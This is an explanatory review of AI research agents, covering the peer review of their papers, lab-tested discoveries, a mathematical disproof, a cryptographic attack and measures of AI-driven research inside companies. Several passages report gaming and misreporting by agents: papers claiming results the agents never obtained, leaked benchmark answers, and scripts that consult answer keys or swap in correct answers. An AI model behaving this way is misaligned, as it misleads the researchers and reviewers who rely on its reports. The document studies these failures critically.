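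Reviewers seldom rerun code, so even a unanimous committee can fail to notice that the agents never obtained the results they reported. Most of the 135 papers in *Into the Unknown* failed their integrity check, often for faults that a reader could find only in the code and logs. In the workshop trial, the developers inspected the code before choosing what to submit, so the papers' credibility rested partly on a human check that the reviewers didn't make.

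Defenders of these trials can reply that human papers face the same test, and that accepted human papers contain errors too. This is a fair answer if the claim is only that an agent can write a publishable paper, but it doesn't show that agents' papers are as reliable as human ones. Reviewers largely trust that authors did what they describe, and a human author has a reputation to lose. The time it takes to write a paper also limits how many a careless human can produce, and agents have largely removed that limit.

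### The load on reviewers and the new rules

At $140 a paper, someone could generate as many papers as were submitted to the 2025 computational linguistics meeting (8,300) for about $1.2 million. Jeff Clune, one of The AI Scientist's developers, told Scientific American that he expects a lot of "slop and garbage" in the short term. Yanan Sui, senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, said AI-written papers would probably make things much worse. It is hard to measure how much this has already happened because, as Sui admits, journals and conferences usually can't detect such papers reliably.

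A flood of AI-written papers could also change which human papers are accepted. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) names one risk in its title. Suppose a conference always accepts 25% of its submissions and receives 10,000. If someone adds 2,000 worthless papers and all of them are rejected, the number of accepted papers rises from 2,500 to 3,000, so the original papers' chance of acceptance rises from 25% to 30% without any improvement in their quality.

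Conferences can also use AI to review papers. The organisers of AAAI-26, a large AI conference, tested this at full scale, and *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports a cost of less than $1 per paper. In 5,834 survey responses, authors and reviewers rated the AI reviews above human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The survey was optional and measured opinions, so it can't show that the AI reviews led to better decisions. Cheap reviews could help committees keep up with submissions, but agents can also use AI reviewers to polish their papers, as ScientistTwo does.

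Some venues have restricted what they accept. ICLR's main conference doesn't allow papers written purely by AI, according to Sui, and authors who use AI must explain how. According to *I asked Claude to write a fake scientific paper* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia researcher, the preprint server arXiv has stopped taking review articles that haven't passed peer review because of the volume of poor AI-written ones. Sakana AI marks its system's papers as AI-generated and recommends that others do the same. Agents4Science required authors to state AI's share of the work at each of four stages, which an expert quoted by Scimex considered far more useful than a ban.

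These rules also limit peer review as a test of autonomy. Developers who follow a ban on purely AI-written papers can submit only work that people helped produce, unless the conference makes an exception, as the ICLR workshop did. Future acceptances at conferences with such bans will therefore mostly be evidence about co-pilot mode.

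## Findings confirmed in the laboratory or by proof

Peer reviewers judge how well a paper supports its claim. A laboratory experiment or a proof tests the claim itself, so a finding that passes may be sound even if the agents wrote a poor paper about it. How much credit the agents deserve depends on who set the goal, who chose what to test and how much people already knew.

### Nanobodies from the Virtual Lab

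The Virtual Lab is a team of AI agents that James Zou at Stanford assigned to work on COVID-19. It designed nanobodies, small antibody fragments that can attach to the virus. According to *Virtual lab of artificial intelligence agents accelerating nanobody design against SARS-CoV-2 variants*, one agent acted as principal investigator, setting the agenda and combining the team's ideas. Others acted as immunologist, machine-learning expert and biologist, and a critic looked for errors and faulty logic.

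The agents built a design pipeline out of existing programs, starting from four known nanobodies:

1. ESM, a language model trained on protein sequences, evaluated possible mutations.
2. AlphaFold-Multimer, which predicts how proteins fit together, modelled the mutated nanobodies.
3. Rosetta, a program for modelling molecules, refined the structures.
4. A weighted score combined the results and ranked the designs.

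This produced 92 nanobodies, and two of them stood out in laboratory binding tests. An altered version of the nanobody Nb21 gained the ability to bind to two newer variants of the virus, JN.1 and KP.3, and an altered version of another, Ty1, gained the ability to bind to JN.1. Each differed from its original by only four single amino acid substitutions.

People chose the virus and made and tested the proteins, and other scientists had already created the starting nanobodies and the three programs. The agents chose and combined the tools and selected the mutations, which is a substantial part of the design work. Mitchener and colleagues write that the Virtual Lab's nanobodies neutralise the virus, but a binding test cannot establish this, because a nanobody can bind to a virus without stopping it from infecting cells.

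### Robin's candidate for macular degeneration

FutureHouse, a non-profit research organisation, gave its system Robin a disease and asked for a treatment. The disease was dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of vision loss. Rodriques, Hinks and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating end-to-end scientific discovery with Robin*, describe three rounds of work:

1. Robin searched the literature and proposed helping a layer of cells at the back of the eye to engulf and clear away debris. People tested ten molecules it had evaluated. Robin analysed the data and found that one of them, Y-27632, increased this clearing in cell culture. Y-27632 blocks an enzyme called Rho kinase, or ROCK.
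2. Robin proposed an experiment to find out why. People did it, and Robin's analysis showed that the molecule had raised the activity of a gene for a pump that moves fats out of cells.
3. Robin used the first results to suggest more molecules. The best of these was ripasudil, another ROCK inhibitor, which doctors in Japan already use to treat glaucoma.

Rodriques and colleagues credit Robin with all the hypotheses, choices of experiment and data analyses. People did the physical experiments and wrote the manuscript. The project took two and a half months, from the first idea for Robin to submitting the paper.

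Other scientists soon questioned how new the idea was. In *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Tran points to earlier work that had proposed ROCK inhibitors for macular degeneration. Konrad Kording, a neuroscientist at the University of Pennsylvania, thought anyone in the field would have recognised the hypothesis as meaningful. FutureHouse replied that, to its knowledge, nobody had proposed these drugs for the dry form of the disease. Its ophthalmologist, Ali Ghareeb, argued that the wet and dry forms share early changes but have different genetic risks and progress differently.

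Both sides may be right, because the step from one form to the other was short but nobody seems to have taken it. FutureHouse itself said the discovery was not a "move 37" moment, meaning a bold leap that people would not have made.

The paper *Nature* published in May 2026 included tests in human retinal cells and a second candidate, KL001, which acts on the cells' daily rhythm. FutureHouse knows of no earlier proposal to treat the disease this way. KL001 therefore has a better claim to novelty than ripasudil, but it is further from use because nobody has given it to a person. Nature Asia notes that treatments from Robin would still need preclinical tests and clinical trials. It also reports that Robin's developers expect a scientist always to be involved, which is more modest than FutureHouse's original statement that the "intellectual framework was entirely AI-driven".

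### Co-Scientist's leukaemia drugs

Gottweis and colleagues first asked Google's Co-Scientist to match 2,300 approved drugs with 34 types of cancer, then focused on acute myeloid leukaemia. Oncologists chose five of the 30 top-ranked drugs to test on leukaemia cells, and three of the five worked.

The most potent drug was binimetinib, which is already approved for melanoma. An earlier clinical trial in leukaemia had found that it did little for patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist suggested giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead. The laboratory tests confirmed that the drug can harm leukaemia cells, but they couldn't show whether newly diagnosed patients would respond better.

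The researchers then asked for drugs with no earlier laboratory evidence against this leukaemia. Experts chose three of the suggested drugs, and one of them, KIRA6, had a clear effect. The table gives the concentration needed to halve cell growth, so a lower number means a stronger effect.

| Cells | Concentration of KIRA6 (nanomolar) |
|---|---|
| KG-1a (leukaemia) | 10 |
| NOMO-1 (leukaemia) | 144 |
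| TK6 (non-cancerous control) | 180 |
| HL-60 (leukaemia) | 870 |
| MOLM-13 (leukaemia) | 1,750 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise that KG-1a cells were 18 times as sensitive to KIRA6 as the non-cancerous cells. But two of the four kinds of leukaemia cell were less sensitive than the non-cancerous cells, so a dose strong enough to stop them would probably harm healthy cells first. The researchers suggest that KIRA6 works best on primitive, stem-like leukaemia cells. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

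They also tested seven combinations of drugs that Co-Scientist had proposed. In MOLM-13 cells, most of the drugs strengthened one another's effects. In KG-1a cells, some did, while others interfered with one another. Gottweis and colleagues describe all these experiments as a viability check, since success in a dish doesn't guarantee that a drug will help a patient.

### Liver scarring and a rare comparison

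In a second project, Co-Scientist looked for ways to treat liver fibrosis, or scarring. Gary Peltz's laboratory at Stanford could test drugs on organoids, small pieces of liver-like tissue grown from human cells. Co-Scientist proposed targets among the proteins that control gene activity, and experts chose three of its top-ranked hypotheses. Drugs against two of the three targets reduced scarring without poisoning the cells.

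Peltz had also picked two drugs himself, and neither worked, according to Google DeepMind (2026). This is one of the few direct comparisons between an agent's suggestions and an expert's, but it covers only five drugs. If two of the five work, both would be among Co-Scientist's three picks 30% of the time by chance alone.

The test looks reasonable. *AI‐Assisted Drug Re‐Purposing for Human Liver Fibrosis* reports that the laboratory tested 25 drugs, and that three already known to reduce scarring also did so in the organoids. The best of Co-Scientist's suggestions was vorinostat, an approved cancer drug. Google DeepMind says the drug blocked 91% of a damage response that can drive scarring. That figure refers to changes in how cells package their DNA after a chemical signal that promotes scarring, not to scarring itself.

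A few papers had already linked one of the two successful drugs to liver fibrosis. For that drug, Co-Scientist picked out a neglected idea, which can be as useful as proposing a new one.

### An answer the researchers already had

The third project was about how nearly identical pieces of DNA had spread to so many species of bacteria. These pieces can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They build their own protein shells but need tails from phages (viruses that infect bacteria) to get into new cells. Co-Scientist worked for two days, and its top-ranked hypothesis was that the DNA uses tails from many different phages.

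José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London had already found this in experiments they had not yet published. In Imperial's *Google’s AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers*, Penadés explains that they deliberately chose a question they had explored themselves. They had been thinking about it for more than ten years.

Comparing two days with ten years overstates Co-Scientist's achievement, because the system could read papers that came out of those ten years. One of them, from 2023, described how these pieces of DNA take tails from phages. The team assumed at the time that the DNA could take tails only from phages infecting the same cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer partly because it overlooked that supposed limit. Penadés has acknowledged that every part of the answer had already been published, and he credits the system with putting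 the parts together. If he had not known the answer, he would still have needed the experiments to find out whether the hypothesis was true.

### Kosmos and findings from existing data

Kosmos analyses existing data, so scientists have mostly checked its findings against other analyses and datasets. Mitchener and colleagues present seven findings. They consider four of them new contributions, and the other three match results that researchers had already reached.

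One of the four findings concerns scarring of the heart. Researchers gave Kosmos public genetic data and told it which software packages to use. The method treats inherited differences in protein levels as a natural experiment. If people born with more of a protein have less scarring, the protein may be protective. Kosmos and human analysts each identified 32 proteins, 31 of which were the same, and both ranked a protein called SOD2 first.

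To explain the result, Kosmos then proposed that a genetic variant disrupts a site where a small RNA molecule attaches and controls how much SOD2 the cell makes. Databases of predicted binding sites show no such site at that position, so the proposed mechanism had no support, though the statistics were right. This fits the earlier finding that Kosmos is much less accurate when it interprets results than when it analyses data. Mitchener and colleagues think the gap arises because Kosmos tends to confuse statistically significant results with scientifically valuable ones.

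Kosmos's most original finding came from the brains of ageing mice. The researchers wanted to know why neurons in the entorhinal cortex, where Alzheimer's damage appears early, are so vulnerable. Kosmos found that *Atp10a* became less active there with age. This gene belongs to a family called flippases, which keep a certain fat on the inner side of the cell membrane. Kosmos checked whether other flippases made up for the loss and found that nine of them had declined too. When the fat reaches the outside, it acts as an "eat-me" signal to microglia, the brain's immune cells. Kosmos therefore examined the microglia and found that genes for engulfing cells had become more active.

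The researchers who created the data had not noticed this. A dataset from another group showed the same changes, though smaller, and data from people in an early stage of Alzheimer's showed a similar trend, so the pattern is unlikely to be a quirk of one dataset. The explanation is less certain, because Mitchener and colleagues report no experiment that altered the flippases to see whether microglia then removed the neurons.

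Finding the good results in a Kosmos report takes expert time. Each discovery comes with about 25 claims, so at the overall accuracy of 79.4%, a reader can expect about five to be wrong. Mitchener and colleagues know of no automated way to find them reliably. They estimate that a run does the equivalent of 4.1 months of expert work, while their collaborators put it at 6.1 months. More than half of the lower figure comes from allowing 15 minutes for each of the 1,500 papers Kosmos reads per run. A scientist who knows the field would skip most of those papers, so the estimate is a better measure of how much Kosmos does than of how much time it saves.

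Scientists can't intervene in the middle of a Kosmos run, but they can with OpenScientist, an open-source system built on Claude Code. It searches the medical literature and writes and runs code to investigate a scientist's question. According to Scripps AI Enablement's *OpenScientist*, it works through ten rounds of feedback by default, and a person can comment between rounds. Eric Landsness and Randall Bateman, who worked on Kosmos, also co-wrote *OpenScientist* (2026), which describes the system as semi-autonomous and says it aims to speed up biomedical discovery with results that others can verify. Commenting between rounds would let a scientist reject an explanation like the missing binding site before Kosmos-style analysis built on it, if the scientist recognised the error.

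### The materials that A-Lab made

A laboratory result can also mislead if the measurement can't distinguish the claimed finding from something else. The best-known dispute of this kind concerns A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and heats powders to make inorganic materials. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, who described it in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (2023), wanted it to close the gap between how fast computers propose materials and how fast chemists can make them.

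People gave A-Lab a list of 58 computer-predicted compounds to make. A-Lab chose recipes, ran them and used software to identify the products. According to Chemistry World, it worked for 17 days without human intervention, running about 21 experiments a day, and its developers reported 41 new compounds, or 71% of the targets.

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, quickly found what he called "very serious problems" with the analysis. He then examined the work with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University. One problem was that A-Lab identified each powder by comparing its X-ray pattern with the one expected from the target. Different crystals can produce very similar patterns, especially if they contain the same elements in a slightly different arrangement, so a good match doesn't always prove that the target is there. The other problem was that the compounds may not have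 been new.

Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab team, defended the project as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can achieve. He presented further evidence that the powders contained the right ingredients, but this is limited support because the dispute was about how the atoms were arranged. He conceded that a person could analyse the X-ray patterns better than A-Lab had, according to VentureBeat's *AI meets materials science*.

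In *Author Correction*, which the journal published later, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that by "new" they had meant new to the system that predicted the materials, "not necessarily new to science". They rechecked the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also removed one compound from the discussion because it had been included in the training data by mistake. The paper's title was changed from "novel materials" to "inorganic materials".

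A-Lab's robots made 36 of 58 target materials in 17 days. That success rate of 62% is still respectable, so as a machine for making powders, A-Lab did most of what its developers said it did. The claim of discovery held up much less well, and correcting the record took more than a year. The developers did the new analysis themselves, but outside reviewers assessed it.

### A proof and a working attack

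Mathematicians can check a claim without materials, patients or a robot. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which Paul Erdős proposed in 1946. The question is how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a line give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found that a carefully scaled grid does slightly better:

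n^(1 + C / log log n)

Here C is a constant. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. The model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangements have at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero.

The model built on Erdős's idea. His grid corresponds to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs of points at the same distance. It then used known theorems to show that suitable number systems exist.

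OpenAI's researchers had given the general-purpose model a collection of Erdős problems, and it wrote this proof in one attempt. People then used the coding agent Codex to improve the explanation, and outside mathematicians checked, simplified and generalised the proof. Daniel Litt, one of the nine who commented in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues), writes that it did not take him long to convince himself the proof was correct. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton later showed that δ can be 0.014.

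Few people dispute that the result is new, but mathematicians differ over what kind of advance it is. Thomas Bloom calls the construction a natural but far from trivial extension of Erdős's, and notes that it introduces no powerful new geometric tools. Tim Gowers was relieved that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, which he thinks would have needed a major new idea. He would still have recommended the paper without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals.

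Cryptography offers a similar advantage when an attack can run on a computer. HAWK is an experimental system for digital signatures, which show that a message is authentic. Its designers intended it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review as a candidate for a US standard. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* reported an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys, though nobody was using the system to protect real data.

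One researcher ran the project with agents based on Claude Mythos Preview. The researcher knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and mostly gave advice on things like keeping track of ideas and choosing software. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours, and the model use cost roughly $100,000. One agent rejected the key idea too early, but another pursued it and the two eventually agreed. The agents wrote a program that carried out the attack, which made the result easy to check. Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026) also presents the weakness as real, although the university employs some of HAWK's designers.

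Anthropic published a second result with it, an attack on a deliberately weakened version of AES, a widely used encryption standard. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes the two results as very different in quality. The AES attack is also harder to check, because it needs far too much data to run and people had to verify it by reading the argument. Claude took about a week to find the attack, and two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct, so checking can become the bottleneck even in a mathematical field.

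Claude at first insisted that nobody could improve on existing attacks on AES, and later tried to switch to another target. The researcher told it to keep going and look for something worth publishing. These messages contained no cryptography, but without them the agents would have stopped or worked on something else.

### What the case reports leave out

Some of these reports say how many candidates people tested, which makes it possible to compare successes with failures.

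| Case | Tested | Succeeded | Who chose the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virtual Lab | 92 nanobodies | 2 with notable new binding | The agents' scoring system |
| Co-Scientist, first leukaemia test | 5 drugs | 3 | Oncologists, from a list of 30 |
| Co-Scientist, second leukaemia test | 3 drugs | 1 | Experts, from a ranked list |
| Co-Scientist, liver fibrosis | 3 targets | 2 | Experts, from top-ranked hypotheses |
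| A-Lab, after correction | 58 compounds | 36 | People, from computer predictions |

Readers can't use these rates to rank the systems, because some tests are much harder to pass than others. Even three successes out of five may mean little if many drugs would pass. If 20% of comparable drugs stopped leukaemia cells from growing in a dish, five random picks would include at least three successes about 6% of the time. If 40% did, the chance would be about 32%. Gottweis and colleagues don't report how randomly chosen drugs perform in their test, so readers can't tell how much Co-Scientist's ranking helped.

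Failures that happen before a test are harder to find. Mitchener and colleagues mention that preliminary runs behind three of their seven findings, including those on cooled mice and SOD2, had a different focus and different results, depending on how people had prepared the data. They don't show those earlier runs, and they warn that repeated runs of Kosmos may not reach the same discoveries.

Selection matters less for a proof, since a correct proof stays correct however many attempts failed before it. It still matters for predicting how a model will do on the next problem. Litt observes that the best autonomous work in mathematics has come from trying lists of problems and solving some of them. OpenAI's announcement omits how many Erdős problems were on its list and how many the model failed to solve. Anthropic describes several weaker results alongside its two main ones, but doesn't say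 how many ciphers Claude studied without finding anything.

Experts also removed weak candidates before most of the laboratory tests. The leukaemia results show what Co-Scientist can do together with a group of oncologists, who might have chosen equally good drugs without it. To find out, researchers could test three sets of drugs under the same conditions, without the people running the tests knowing which set a drug came from: one that oncologists choose from Co-Scientist's list, one that they choose without it, and one drawn at random from the 2,300. Peltz's comparison of his own picks with Co-Scientist's comes closest to this, but a clear answer would require dozens of drugs in each set, not two or three.

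## What everyday use of research agents shows

Published discoveries cover only the projects that somebody chose to write up. Records of everyday use also include the routine work around those projects, so they are better evidence of what people hand over to agents. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* similarly argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies.

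OpenAI and Anthropic hold that evidence, and they have an interest in it because they sell the agents. They also count their own agents' work and decide what to publish. A high figure makes their products look good, but it can also strengthen calls to slow them down, so the direction of any bias is unclear. The largest record from outside these companies comes from 35 laboratories that ran 936 agents and released the full archive of their work.

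### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. It defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), posted on 6 September, announced that the company had reached this goal. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI did so according to OpenAI's own metrics. The company's next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

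The definition requires less autonomy than the AI lab proposal, because someone has to define each task. It is closest to level 2 on King's scale of autonomy, where people still intervene repeatedly.

By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. OpenAI counts eight hours as a workday, so this is about 25 hours of agent time, or roughly one agent running around the clock for each person. Until June, agents had run for fewer total hours than the staff worked. Use is very uneven. The median researcher uses more than $600 of model time a day at public prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile uses more than $7,000. OpenAI's "researchers" also include people who build infrastructure or manage projects.

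Running time measures effort. To measure success, OpenAI had an agent classify the outcomes of tasks researchers had delegated. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the last six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Those tasks are shorter than the longest ones in the definition of the intern, and OpenAI says agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The success rates also exclude tasks with uncertain outcomes, which are common in research.

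OpenAI then sorted the agents' output into six phases of AI research: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Every kind of work grew between January and August, and agents took on much more technical help and monitoring of runs. High-level planning remained a very small fraction of the text they produced. Counting text understates planning, because a decision to abandon a project can take one sentence while a program takes thousands of words. But OpenAI says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas and results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

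Some of the best evidence that the agents are useful is a drop in requests for human help. Researchers post fewer requests in one of the main technical support channels, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where the questions have gone. Several teams report falling attendance at their office hours for struggling experimenters, and one has stopped holding them. This fits the shadow evaluations, in which agents were good at repairing broken computing environments but bad at choosing research directions.

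### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Anthropic estimates that its model Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presents this as one of three measures that would let the public follow AI development. The method, according to the Chinese news report IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), had four steps:

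1. Anthropic drew up a list of about 15,000 model-development tasks from a sample of its work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026.
2. It grouped them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the most specific level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much AI contributed.
4. A separate Claude model, acting as judge, assigned a level of automation.

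The levels come from Epoch AI and run from AL0, where AI is not used, to AL5, where it needs no human involvement. At AL4, the AI completes most of a task from high-level prompts and people only supervise. The judge found no work at AL5. It rated Claude as at least a collaborator in more than 90% of the work.

Claude models both investigated and judged, so they may have applied the same mistaken standard for what counts as leading. Models also tend to judge their own mistakes leniently, but nobody has shown whether that raises or lowers this estimate. Having people rate a random sample of the tasks would help to find out.

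The jump from under 1% to 26% may also make the change look more abrupt than it was. Suppose that in February Claude did almost enough on 25 of every 100 tasks to count as leading them, and by August it did slightly more and passed the threshold. The index would rise by 25 points after a modest improvement. The index also doesn't measure whether Claude did the work well or whether the work was worth doing.

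Anthropic has separately tested one of the harder skills, choosing what to do next. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an experiment that measured how often Claude picked a better next step than the human researcher at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to the article, Claude did so 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. These results are more encouraging than the agents' poor decisions in LabBench, but the two are hard to compare because people had already brought Anthropic's sessions to the point where a choice was needed, and humans are more likely to choose badly at difficult moments.

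### An outside estimate of the speed-up

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining whether AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's staff held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

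Using Anthropic's version of an index that combines benchmark scores, METR estimates that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but calls this substantially uncertain. On that guess, AI would account for about 0.7 of the rise from 1 to 1.9.

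The estimate applies only to well-specified tasks, a limit that is easy to overlook. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) makes a broader claim, reporting that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it isn't clear how well it applies to more complex work. He also reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration.

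Outsiders can't fully check the estimate. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. That makes the estimate more credible than a company's figure alone, but readers have to trust METR's reading of the hidden evidence.

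Surveys of staff are a weaker source. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. METR's reasons included the survey's sample size, the framing of its questions, and METR's own earlier finding that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such surveys.

### A society of 936 agents

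The broadest public record of agents doing research comes from a study led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, a website for discussing preprints. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes it in detail. Over 12 weeks the project grew from one laboratory to five and then to 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but they were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers.

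The agents, about two-thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and posted them to a shared preprint server. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created. Most of the experiments trained or examined small open-weight language models, so other agents could check a result by running code. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files they came from.

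The ledger applies the remedy for misattribution on a large scale, and it seems to have worked. Agents audited headline findings by recomputing them from the saved files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. Like any such check, this audit would pass a number from a faulty experiment if the experiment had saved it.

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected themselves before publication, 32 times in total, often within hours of announcing a result. Agents reported many failures too, with only 22.6% of all the studies finding support for their main hypothesis. Once the community gave negative results the same credit as positive ones, agents cited both equally often. Gunsilius and colleagues saw the opposite when they asked agents for a compelling finding, which suggests that an agent's honesty depends heavily on what its instructions and surroundings reward.

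### Reviews with and without the code

In the final week, one laboratory's agents founded a journal, which handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or less than four cents each. Most of its referees read only the text. At one point the credits ran out and the referees stopped, so the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes it had found a serious fault in each:

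- One program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- One prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- One script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

Less than two minutes after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

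The text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they also raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions openly described the limitation. The editor wrote that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one", which gives authors who have to satisfy them a reason to hide weaknesses rather than admit them.

Another agent turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into programs and ran them on the stored data. About half of the major criticisms (77 of 156) overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones, and only running them showed which ones would. The experiment also shows that cheap reviews in computational fields would be more useful if each objection had to come with a test.

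Interpretation was the weakest part of the agents' work, as it was for Kosmos. In 68% of the 552 abstracts that reported null results, the agents treated the lack of a significant effect as proof that no effect existed. This is a basic error, because a small or noisy experiment can easily miss a real effect. Some agents also mistook technical faults for findings. One plotted thousands of error messages from an overloaded service as a "collapse" in a model's ability to improve itself.

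### Few new ideas

Ahmad, Schmidgall and their colleagues compared 202 of the agents' studies with matched preprints that people posted in the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts out of 10 without seeing who wrote them.

| Quality | Agents' average score minus the human average |
|---|---|
| Claims that match the evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
| Detail needed to reproduce the work | +1.27 |
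| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

The agents' overall advantage in the study came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from the human ones. The higher scores were therefore probably due more to that process than to the agents, though Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) summed up the study as finding that the agents' research was more rigorous than human research.

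The study also gives a reason to doubt the scores. It tested 21 hosted set-ups for judging papers from the text alone, and all failed a simple check that used scrambled text. The Gemini judges also read only the text, so they could reward a paper for describing rigorous work that the agent had not done.

The gap in novelty was much larger in a closer comparison. The agents' most popular subject was continual learning, the problem of teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. The researchers compared 125 agent studies on this subject with 166 human papers accepted by major conferences. Among the human papers, 90% introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. In addition, 76% of the human papers proposed a solution and beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% of the agents' studies. In most of their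 studies, the agents diagnosed a fault in a test they had built themselves and went no further.

This comparison puts the agents at a disadvantage because conferences select human papers for novelty and for beating earlier methods, while the agents' studies passed no such filter. Many human projects that failed to beat the baseline never reached a conference. The agents' community also rewarded negative results, which would lower their rate of successful solutions. Rejected human submissions would be a fairer comparison group. Maier also reports that when agents and people had asked the same question, only the people turned the answer into a method or benchmark that others could use. The conference filter is less likely to explain that difference.

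In mathematics, a community of agents has done better. *Autonomous Mathematical Discovery in an Open-World Multi-Agent Environment* (Wesley, 2026) describes the Station, where agents from different model families chose their own directions and built up a shared literature without a central coordinator. Across 12 construction problems and two further case studies, they obtained new results on five problems. One was an arrangement of 604 spheres in 11 dimensions that all touch a central sphere without overlapping. The agents also proved theorems that explain why some of their constructions work.

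The Station's agents started from problems that mathematicians already considered worth solving, and they could check by computer whether a construction was better than the known ones. The 936 agents had only a topic and had to decide for themselves what would count as progress. This contrast resembles the gap between the Research Entrance Exam and *Into the Unknown*, and suggests that agents can produce new ideas when somebody has made clear what those ideas have to achieve.

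### Scientists outside the AI companies

Ordinary scientists' use of these models is harder to observe, and much of the data again comes from the companies. According to eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study*, scientific tasks rose from 6% of Claude use at the start of 2025 to over 7% by August. This is a share of all use, so the amount of scientific use could have grown much faster. The figure doesn't show how much of that use was original research, or whether the answers were right.

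OpenAI has published case studies in which outside scientists used GPT-5 to combine known results, review literature, speed up calculations and prove open propositions. The collection also documents limitations. OpenAI chose the cases and describes them as work "in the hands of experts", so they show what co-pilot mode can achieve but not how often it succeeds.

Torres (2026), in *No. 036*, summarises Yue Shen's account of his team's entry in a protein design competition. The team divided its agents into a coordinator, executors and a reviewer. The separate reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents made the same assumptions.

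Better evidence would come from a trial that randomly chose which research groups got agents and which went without. The trial would have to last long enough to count confirmed findings rather than drafts and code, since the groups with agents would almost certainly produce more of those.

The large analysis of papers that Bisht and colleagues cite found that scientists who used AI published more, while the range of topics across science shrank. Both can be true if AI helps most on topics with plentiful data and many scientists therefore move to those topics. But the analysis compares people who chose to use AI with people who didn't, and productive scientists may have adopted it sooner. It also covers many kinds of AI, most of them much older than research agents, so it can't show that agents narrow science.

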